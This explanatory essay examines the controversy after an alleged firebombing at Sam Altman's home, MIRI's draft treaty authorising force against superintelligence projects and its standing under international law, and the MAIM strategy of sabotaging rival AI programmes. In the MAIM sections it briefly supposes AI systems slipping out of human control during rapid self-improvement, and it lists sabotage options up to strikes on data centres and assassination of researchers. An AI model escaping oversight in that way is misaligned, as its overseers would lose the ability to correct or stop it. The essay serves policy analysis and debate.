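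But an argument that relies on the prediction alone also applies to the people who build AI. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". As Platformer points out, he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A critic could answer that the executives present the danger as manageable, while Yudkowsky says nobody can manage it, and that despair drives people to arson. That distinction is reasonable, but a frightened reader might be just as enraged by someone who builds a technology after calling it the greatest threat to humanity.

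It is unclear what the second premise adds. Talk of airstrikes could make violence in general seem more acceptable, so that a reader used to the idea of bombing a building abroad finds it easier to imagine burning one at home. It could also discourage private attacks by persuading frightened people that the remedy lies with governments and that such attacks would serve no purpose. PauseAI makes a similar argument about activism, that without peaceful movements, desperate individuals would act alone. No one has measured either effect, and one suspect's document cannot show which is larger.

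A case from November 2025 gives the critics somewhat stronger evidence because it involved a group's leader. Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of Stop AI, allegedly assaulted another of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and then disappeared. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. No one has reported that he attacked an AI company, and Stop AI removed him. But he had spent years in a movement with explicit rules against violence, and if the reports are right, those rules did not prevent him from becoming violent.

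The third premise is plausible as a prediction, because among millions of listeners a few will draw violent conclusions from almost any claim about mortal danger. Krishnan's phrase "logical outcome" suggests a stronger reading, that violence follows from the belief. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* supplies the step from belief to violence. It quotes Stop AI describing its protests as a way to slow OpenAI down in the "attempted murder of everyone", and argues that someone who takes this literally will see killing Altman as self-defense. Ordinary morality does let a bystander use force against a murderer when the police are absent, so such language is riskier than a forecast of extinction alone.

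Some critics go further and speak of "stochastic terrorism", which means spreading hostile messages that make violence likely somewhere, though nobody can predict who will commit it or when. Applying the term to the writers discussed here stretches it, because people usually reserve it for speakers who vilify a target and seem content with the result. The writers' advocacy also falls far short of the American legal standard for incitement. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and someone who asks governments for a treaty in a magazine article meets neither condition.

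Moral responsibility can extend further than legal responsibility, and premise 4 is partly true. A speaker who knows that some listeners are unstable should choose words with that in mind. But if foreseeing violence were enough to make a speaker blameworthy, almost all serious criticism would be blameworthy. Altman at first connected the attack with an article about him in *The New Yorker* that he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. If a critical magazine profile can count as a cause of arson, the premise needs a further test, such as whether the speaker lied, praised violence, or ignored warnings that followers were turning to it.

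Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he does not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as permission for extreme acts, and that preventing this has to be continuous work.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Half of his reply builds on his comparison with domestic law. He grants that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it, but argues that people can avoid force only if it comes from few sources. Private violence adds too many to track, since nobody can know what every angry stranger might punish. He wants Altman to face exactly one new threat, the law against building superintelligence, and to be able to avoid it by not building any.

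Yudkowsky also argues that private violence would not work. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it had ordered. If a researcher died, another would make the same discovery a few months later. He contrasts this with a campaign against coal, in which closing a single power plant does a little good. In his view, stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die slightly later. When people ask why he doesn't attack an AI company himself, he asks whether news of his arrest would convince them that superintelligence would never happen.

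He agrees that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, and says that they do, but that they cannot always succeed because mental illness is so common. He thinks it would be foolish to let "the whim of any madman" decide what anyone may say about a danger to the whole species.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that violence follows logically from his beliefs. A person can consistently believe that AI will kill everyone and that burning a gate in San Francisco does nothing to prevent it. The argument is a weaker answer to the claim that his words make violence more likely, because the people most likely to turn violent are the least likely to follow the reasoning to its end.

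### Wrong, or only useless?

Several readers noticed an uncomfortable feature of the argument from futility, which is that it seems to leave open that murder would be acceptable if it did save the world. Yudkowsky compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies in a futile attempt to cure a child's cancer. The comparison doesn't cover what the parent should do if killing the puppies would help.

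Yudkowsky deliberately argues that violence fails. He remarks that some people would not believe him if he said that his side has morals, whereas the futility argument requires no trust in anyone's character. That is sensible when the audience is hostile, but it is a problem for the few readers who are tempted by violence. One commenter on the essay suggested that the attacker may have reasoned that Altman speeds up the race and that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky's own account allows for "slightly more time", and a person who expects the end of the world may value even a few months. Persuading that reader that violence is futile requires the further claim that the political damage would lose more time than the attack gained.

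Still, futility has some moral weight. Defensive force is normally justified only if it is necessary and has some chance of stopping the attack. If Altman's death would leave the danger unchanged, killing him would not defend anyone, and the self-defense reasoning that Garry's List describes fails by its own standard. It also fails the requirement that the threat be imminent, since nobody claims that OpenAI was about to end the world that night.

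In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky made an argument that would condemn the firebomber even if the violence worked. He argued that evolution has made people very good at finding noble reasons for harmful acts, so anyone who concludes that he must do something terrible for the greater good should distrust that conclusion more than the rule against the act. But governments consist of human beings too, and an airstrike on a data center may kill innocent technicians. Yudkowsky cannot forbid all killing of innocent people to prevent a speculative disaster without giving up his own policy. He has to say that a coalition of states may do what a private person may not, because other governments, courts and intelligence services can check its reasoning before it acts, though after Iraq it is fair to question how much they would.

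### When the state is the lawless one

The distinction between lawful and unlawful force depends on the state following its own rules, and Yudkowsky limits his description to "a high-functioning ideal state". Many governments punish people unpredictably or exempt themselves from the law. A commenter on his essay raised the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought King Charles I and claimed to be defending legal norms that the Crown had broken. On that view, force is acceptable because it follows known rules, and its use by a state is only a rough sign that it does.

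In the case of AI, some governments would do better on this test than others. A coalition that announced its ban and gave a public warning before striking would mostly pass. If a great power secretly sabotaged a rival's training run while its own companies kept training, the sabotage would be much closer to the unpredictable violence that Yudkowsky condemns, even though a state carried it out. A government that bombed a site on false evidence would also fail, since the victims could not have avoided the attack by obeying the rule.

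Predictability cannot be the whole test, though. Suppose a militia published a list of forbidden training runs and promised to burn the home of any executive who ordered one. Its threats would be clear and easy to avoid, but hardly anyone would call them lawful. Yudkowsky can reply that once one militia does this, others will publish their own lists, and people will again face more sources of violence than they can track. That explains why a society should want few enforcers, but not why it should accept one enforcer rather than another. The people the militia threatens never gave it authority, and they have no court to appeal to and no way to remove it. Some of this is also true of a coalition that bombs a country that hasn't signed its treaty.

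State lawlessness still does not justify private attacks. The commenter who cited Charles I argued that one should not expect, or even hope, that sane people without any legal recourse will refrain from force against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. That argument covers only people without legal recourse, and in April 2026 an American who feared AI could vote, sue, strike, lobby or march. PauseAI's American branch was preparing a demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress in the same week as the firebombing. Platformer observes that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and sought to weaken the European Union's AI law, and that people who believe they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence. Even so, people who lose a legislative fight still have legal recourse.

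### Research on violent and nonviolent protest

Yudkowsky also says that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often, particularly in countries with functioning police, but he gives no figures. The most relevant experimental evidence is a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021). It pools experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some invented, and then reported how favorably they saw the protesters' cause.

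Nonviolent protest raised support by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), which researchers usually call a small effect, and chance is very unlikely to explain it (p < .00001). The estimate for violent protest was d = –0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from –0.19 to 0.12, which includes a modest loss of support, no change, and a slight gain. The experiments therefore support the claim that peaceful protest increases support, but they do not establish that violence reduces it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the literature reached a similar conclusion and was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work, 80 percent confident that violent ones don't, and only 40 percent confident that violent ones backfire.

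Experiments in which people read an article are a poor model of politics, because participants give an opinion within minutes and nobody measures whether a law changes. Another commenter objected that successful violent groups may frighten people out of calling them violent, which no such experiment could detect, and suspected that journals would be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. The results also apply only loosely to the Altman case, because an attempt to burn down a man's house is very different from a riot or a scuffle with police.

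In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Yudkowsky probably had this kind of statistic in mind. But the campaigns sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Historical studies also have trouble isolating causes, and rebels may take up arms mainly where peaceful methods are already hopeless.

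Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is closer to the American case. Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and estimated that the violent ones moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, enough to tip the presidential election, while nonviolent protests helped the Democrats. Yet Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that local voters' support for public school spending rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Because violence sometimes brings its cause some support, Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that executives and companies are replaceable, which doesn't depend on public opinion.

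There is also some evidence that extremists can help moderates. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that radical outbursts have in the past made a movement's moderate wing more credible. In experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used extreme tactics, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. The participants read about two separate groups, and the benefit presumably shrinks when the public doesn't distinguish between them. Krishnan blurs that distinction by using a single word for everyone who warns about extinction, and any advocate who hesitated to condemn the attack would blur it too.

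## Military action in a draft treaty, and its standing in international law

Yudkowsky's TIME essay covers enforcement in a few sentences, while the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 devotes a whole article to it, with conditions on who may use force, against whom and for how long. They call many of their numbers guesses and expect governments to negotiate a different text. But the draft, unlike the essay, is detailed enough to check against international law.

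### The coalition and its rules

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect sites and propose changes to the technical limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could unilaterally change some of those limits for thirty days. Other states could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations, and any amendment it adopted would take effect without their approval.

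The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, at the site, before it starts, so either side could veto it. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from changing them much.

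Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalent chips into a declared facility and register it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a cluster small enough to stay unregistered could experiment but would struggle to finish a training run that the treaty forbids.

Gathering chips in known places also makes them easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues consider an advantage. They decided against requiring data centers to be far from cities, partly because they think authorities could probably shut down a noncompliant one without much harm to bystanders. This is plausible if the authorities cut off its power, but less plausible if an air force bombs it.

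### From a complaint to Protective Actions

Enforcement among members starts with a formal question. A government that receives one has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend the measures in Article XII, which the draft calls Protective Actions. The draft has no rule removing an accused member's vote, so the Council could not find against the United States or China without that government's agreement.

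Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions on its own decision, without going through this procedure, when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at ASI in violation of the agreement. The draft does not define credible evidence or appoint anyone to weigh it beforehand, so in practice the attacker would decide whether its own evidence was sufficient. The target can be a member, a non-signatory or a private group. The attacker may sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips, destroy AI hardware by military means, or disable particular facilities. Article XII does not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike on a data center would be hard to justify as "necessary and proportionate", as the article requires.

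Scher and colleagues attached several conditions to military action. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", milder measures must come first, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not annex territory, overthrow the government or take resources. It must publish a statement naming the activities it targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once the threat is gone. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat the operation as aggression.

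These conditions would make it harder to use AI safety as a cover for conquest. They would do less to restrain an attacker who is sincere but mistaken, because almost any suspicious AI project could count as time-sensitive. The Council reviews each operation afterward and can act against a member that used force unnecessarily. But it reaches its findings by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. Article XII of a nearly identical draft, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also requires the Council to report its review to a conference of all the members, but the November draft does not.

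Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left the threat of force implicit, as similar agreements often do, but they spelled it out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and because a written article can include limits on abuse. In one passage of MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to conduct narrow operations against facilities developing ASI. In another, Article XII "authorizes" members to act, and the draft uses the same word. The choice of verb matters legally because states can acknowledge only a right they already have, and they cannot authorize one another to bomb a country that never agreed to the treaty.

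### A non-signatory with 2,000 chips

Suppose a country that never joined the treaty has put 2,000 H100-equivalent chips, which would cost about $60 million at 2025 prices, in one building. It must have bought them before the treaty or smuggled them in, since members would normally refuse to sell it any. Members would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with 28-nanometer technology or better. Manufacturers reached that level around 2011, so the rule covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The country could still rent supervised computing power from data centers in member states.

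Before members can act against a dangerous project in a non-signatory country, they have to find it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with about 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. The draft encourages members to look for dangerous projects in non-signatory countries but does not oblige them to. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers. Once someone reports a suspected project, the Council may ask the country for information. The country has no duty to answer or to admit inspectors, because it never accepted the articles that require this.

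Next, the members have to decide what the chips are for. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI systems, points out that law cannot easily define in computational terms when a machine resembles a human mind. Scher and colleagues define ASI by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a half-trained system for that ability, so they add that anyone who develops AI without authorization and in violation of the training limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at ASI.

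The presumption applies to training, so on a strict reading a member would need evidence, beyond the cluster itself, that a forbidden run had started or was about to start. But there would be little time to collect it. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, 2,000 would reach 10^22 FLOP, where authorization becomes necessary, in about an hour and a half, and 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Sanctions take months or years to hurt an economy, so a member could reasonably call the case time-sensitive and skip them.

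It could then corrupt the training run or bomb the building, publish its statement, and stop once the coalition had verified that the chips were gone. The country under attack might have been training a model smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which is already public. The Council would review the operation, but that country could not start a complaint under the draft's dispute procedure, because only members can.

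The same country would have more protection as a member, since the Council would at least have a procedure for hearing its explanation. If it joined and later wanted to leave, it would have to give twelve months' notice and remove its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still be subject to Article XII.

### The ban on force and the claim of self-defense

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The two main exceptions are self-defense and action authorized by the Security Council. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban to every kind of weapon, but cautions that this does not make AI a weapon.

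Article XII relies on self-defense. It cites Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require preemptive action. Some lawyers think a state must wait until an attack has begun. The more permissive view, taken in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, also allows force against an imminent armed attack. Its classic formulation comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

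Preventive force, used against a more distant danger, has much less support. ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a law firm's guide, says preventive force has no valid basis in the UN Charter and that many regard it as aggression. The United States came closest to claiming such a right after September 11, 2001. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes that doctrine as legally contested, though it credits earlier American governments with at least trying to justify their wars legally.

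A training run fits poorly under either view. The country with 2,000 chips isn't attacking anyone and may only want a better chatbot. If the run led to catastrophe, the harm would come from a system its makers no longer controlled, possibly several models later. Lawyers have begun to examine whether a state can unintentionally violate the ban on force through an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines intention and causation under Article 2(4). But even if unintended harm can count as force, someone who trains a model has not yet caused any harm.

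Scher and colleagues could make a better argument based on the last chance to prevent an attack. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that imminence should depend partly on the scale of the expected attack and on whether there will be another opportunity to prevent it. If a superintelligence would be unstoppable once it existed, the last opportunity comes before anyone finishes building it. This argument is serious and might persuade some governments. However, Bethlehem was writing about armed groups that intend to attack, and he also considered how probable the attack was. A coalition would have to show that this particular run was likely to end in disaster, and it could not do so by citing a presumption in its own treaty.

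A state can also plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise illegal act if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But the International Law Commission, the UN body that set out the modern rules on the subject in 2001, ruled out this excuse for breaches of the most fundamental norms, which it says include the ban on aggression.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is illegal if using it would be illegal. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, urges governments to make every effort to announce in advance that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates. Such an announcement may be prudent, but it would be unlawful if the strike itself would be unlawful.

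### Osirak

Israel made a similar last-chance claim of self-defense in 1981. On June 7 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel argued that Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons for use against it, and that it had to strike before the reactor started up because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. Israel had more reason to fear Iraq than a coalition would have to fear a distant training run, because Iraq had fought against Israel in several wars and did not recognize it.

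The Security Council rejected the argument unanimously. In Resolution 487, on June 19, it strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called the raid a serious threat to the international nuclear inspection system, since Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and inspectors had access to the site. The Council imposed no sanctions, but it asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, which Israel never fully did.

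Governments condemned the raid for different reasons. The British ambassador argued that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there was no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected only that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Article XII partly meets the American objection by making force a last resort, but it does not answer the British one.

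Yudkowsky thinks the 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor may have kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded nearly the opposite. In her account, the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, French technicians and inspectors would have made it hard to misuse, and Iraq had been moving toward a weapons option without a firm plan. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret program to enrich uranium, and within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, but its secret effort after 1981 is well documented, which makes Osirak a doubtful example of success.

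*If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for a "treaty and enforcement regime". Scher and colleagues cite it too, along with Israel's strikes on Iran that month and Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty does not permit one state to attack another, so these attacks did not legally enforce it. They show that powerful states sometimes destroy facilities they fear. Scher and colleagues claim only that precedent shows such measures are feasible.

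### What non-signatories owe to a treaty

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party to it unless that state accepts them in writing. The wording of the draft treaty's Article XII conflicts with this rule. It permits action against non-signatories for activities "in violation of" the draft's other articles, but a state cannot violate an article that does not bind it.

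The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and is probably the most successful arms treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they did not break it when they built nuclear weapons. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has any. The Security Council condemned the 1998 tests and urged India and Pakistan to join the treaty, but it did not authorize sanctions or force. The United States imposed its own sanctions and lifted most of them within a few years. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their usual restrictions.

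Scher and colleagues know this history and conclude that a treaty on ASI must allow no such exceptions. But even if the world needs a rule that binds everyone, that doesn't mean a treaty among some states can create one.

States outside a treaty can still accept its rules. Taiwan, for example, is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues would like something similar for AI, since factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A ban could also become customary law, which binds even states that haven't signed the treaty. But that usually takes consistent practice by many states over time, and a state that objects from the start can generally remain exempt.

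An existing legal duty may help the coalition more. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A country that hosts a project which could kill people everywhere may be breaking that duty whether or not it has signed a treaty. This is the legal counterpart of Yudkowsky's argument about Iceland. Other states could then respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement, but which must not involve force.

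### What the Security Council could authorize

The obstacles to justifying force as self-defense mostly disappear if the Security Council acts. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can respond to any "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack. It has read the phrase broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security. In 2004 it ordered all states to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, including states that had joined none of the relevant treaties. In principle, it could declare the development of ASI a threat, require every country to stop and admit inspectors, and authorize force against those that refuse.

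Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A coalition led by the United States and China would start with the support of two of those five. If Russia built the forbidden data center, as in Yudkowsky's 2023 example, it could veto any action against itself. The lawful route is therefore available against most countries, but not against the permanent members or, in practice, their close allies.

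Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent, but their draft treaty does not depend on it. The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among its milder measures, alongside visa bans, and lets a member act without waiting for the Council's answer. They also cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The Council imposed those sanctions under its own authority over all UN members, and no country bombed North Korea.

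Another of their examples is from 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors and claimed authority from older Security Council resolutions. Russia and China denied that those resolutions still allowed force. To avoid a similar dispute, a resolution on ASI would need to specify who may attack, whose finding would permit an attack, and when the permission expires.

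In recent years, lawyers writing about AI have mostly discussed its military use and the institutions that should govern it, and have said little about bombing data centers. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from technology companies require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, compares four designs for a global AI organization and prefers one that governments run with the participation of experts and civil society, which is very different from the draft's council of two. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that even agreements that states enter in good faith would face disputes over intrusive monitoring and over whether promises to share AI's benefits still hold. Disputes over benefits could also affect the draft, which offers access to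 AI chips as one of the main rewards for joining.

### Which versions could be lawful

| Version of enforcement | Standing under present law |
|---|---|
| Members refuse to sell chips to non-signatories | Lawful, apart from possible disputes under trade agreements |
| A member corrupts a training run abroad without physical damage | Disputed |
| A member bombs another member that consented in the treaty but objects now | Doubtful |
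| Members bomb a non-signatory with the Security Council's authorization | Lawful, if they stay within its terms |
| Members bomb a non-signatory on their own authority to stop a training run | Unlawful in almost any realistic case |
| A state bombs a data center from which an AI system is already carrying out an armed attack | Possibly lawful as self-defense |

Cyber sabotage is legally disputed because much of it may not count as a use of force. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* says that corrupting an AI system's training data is unlikely to be a use of force, as are most cyber operations. Stuxnet, however, destroyed machines, and many lawyers think it was a use of force, though no state has asserted this. An operation that falls short of force can still violate the target's sovereignty, but the coalition could try to defend it as a countermeasure. Such sabotage is probably the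 strongest action the coalition could take against a non-signatory and still have a fair legal defense without Security Council authorization.

If a member objects to an attack on its own territory, the attack's legality depends on whether a state can consent to one in advance. There is some precedent in the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the organization intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid if the government in power withdraws it, and the African Union's leaders decide together, while the draft's Article XII lets a single member decide alone. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues could strengthen this part of the draft by requiring a collective decision before an attack, though this would slow the response.

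In the last case in the table, an armed attack has begun, so a state could claim self-defense. However, the government whose territory hosts the system may be innocent. States that attack armed groups on another country's soil argue that its government is unwilling or unable to stop them, but lawyers dispute that doctrine too. For anyone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast, legal permission to use force at this stage would come too late to help.

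A coalition that expected extinction might therefore decide to break the law. NATO had no Security Council authorization when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over the persecution of Albanians in Kosovo, and an independent commission later judged the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Advocates of a strike on a rogue data center could make the same argument. But NATO could point to killings and expulsions that were already happening, while the coalition would be relying on a forecast that AI researchers disagree about.

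## Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence. Each holds back from trying because it expects the others to sabotage its own project. Unlike the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, MAIM doesn't require the United States and China to agree to a halt first.

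Dan Hendrycks is the only AI-risk researcher of the three. He directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman signed. Eric Schmidt formerly headed Google and chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. People who warn about extinction disagree about MAIM, and one of the most detailed critiques of it came from MIRI.

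The three also wrote a short version for TIME, which had published Yudkowsky's article. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagine China on the verge of superintelligence and write that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers to stop it.

### Why states might sabotage a rival

The argument starts from the power a state would have if it alone had superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such a state could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier compared the possible gap in power to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure the weaker side. Russia, for example, would have little reason to believe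 such a promise from the United States, because nothing would hold the Americans to it once they had won.

American and Chinese developers were only months apart in 2025, so it isn't obvious how either country could get far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja say this could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems. They quote Sam Altman's suggestion that AI might do a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

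People are also especially likely to lose control of AI during a recursion, because AI systems would design their successors with very little supervision. A rival therefore has reason to fear both that the developer will keep control and may dominate everyone else, and that it will lose control of an AI that may threaten everyone, including the developer's allies.

The last premise is that sabotage is feasible. In 2025 most AI companies had lax security, and they trained their best models on expensive equipment in very large data centers that they could not easily move underground. Even if such sites could withstand bombing, a hacker or an insider may still be able to sabotage them.

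### From espionage to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the responses on an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building, then moves to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. After that come open cyberattacks, then kinetic strikes on data centers or their power supply, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Moving up one step at a time gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker learn whether milder methods are enough.

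Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* extends the list of sabotage methods to include frequent assassination of leading AI researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI facilities, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across the continental United States. Delaney drew partly on his own thinking, so not all of the list comes from Hendrycks and his co-authors. He expects China to be far less willing to use the more violent methods.

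Hendrycks and colleagues think some version of this standoff will arise by default and that governments should make it safer. States would tell one another which projects they find intolerable and how they would respond. They would prepare cyberattacks in advance so that their first response need not be a missile strike. Companies would build data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, and inspectors with AI tools could eventually verify which projects are which.

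The strangest of these measures is for states to avoid making their AI projects too hard to sabotage. It has a precedent in the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, partly so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. But it is hard to reconcile with another part of the same strategy, which is for AI developers to protect their models' weights from theft. A company could guard its weights closely and leave its power supply exposed, but hackers often use the same weaknesses to steal data and to corrupt it.

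MAIM is not meant to end AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that states could verify a moratorium. It also rejects an American crash program to win a monopoly on superintelligence, because rivals would notice it and might respond with force. It would prefer the great powers to hold one another back for some years and then go through a recursion slowly, under the supervision of several countries. Someone with Yudkowsky's views would accept that outcome only if somebody had first learned how to control a superintelligence.

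### Sabotage beforehand instead of retaliation afterward

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under MAD, a country can own thousands of warheads and its rival responds only if it launches them, whereas under MAIM the rival responds before the superintelligence is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and call it preemption, though lawyers would call much of it preventive.

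Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list the features that made MAD stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, early-warning systems can detect it before it lands, and the victim knows whom to blame. The victim's own weapons would very likely survive and reach their targets. They think most of these features are absent or doubtful in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Wildeford and Delaney are judging MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who did it, and the saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike to retaliate.

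That answers several items on the list, but not a deeper version of the objection. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, points out that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being able to. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. The comparison with Iran doesn't help much here, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an attack, while the United States, China and Russia all have them.

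### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a prediction and a recommendation that readers have often treated as one claim. It predicts that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, or deter it by threatening to. It recommends that they prepare for this and keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim was intended, and a defender of MAIM conceded in the comments that the paper could have been clearer.

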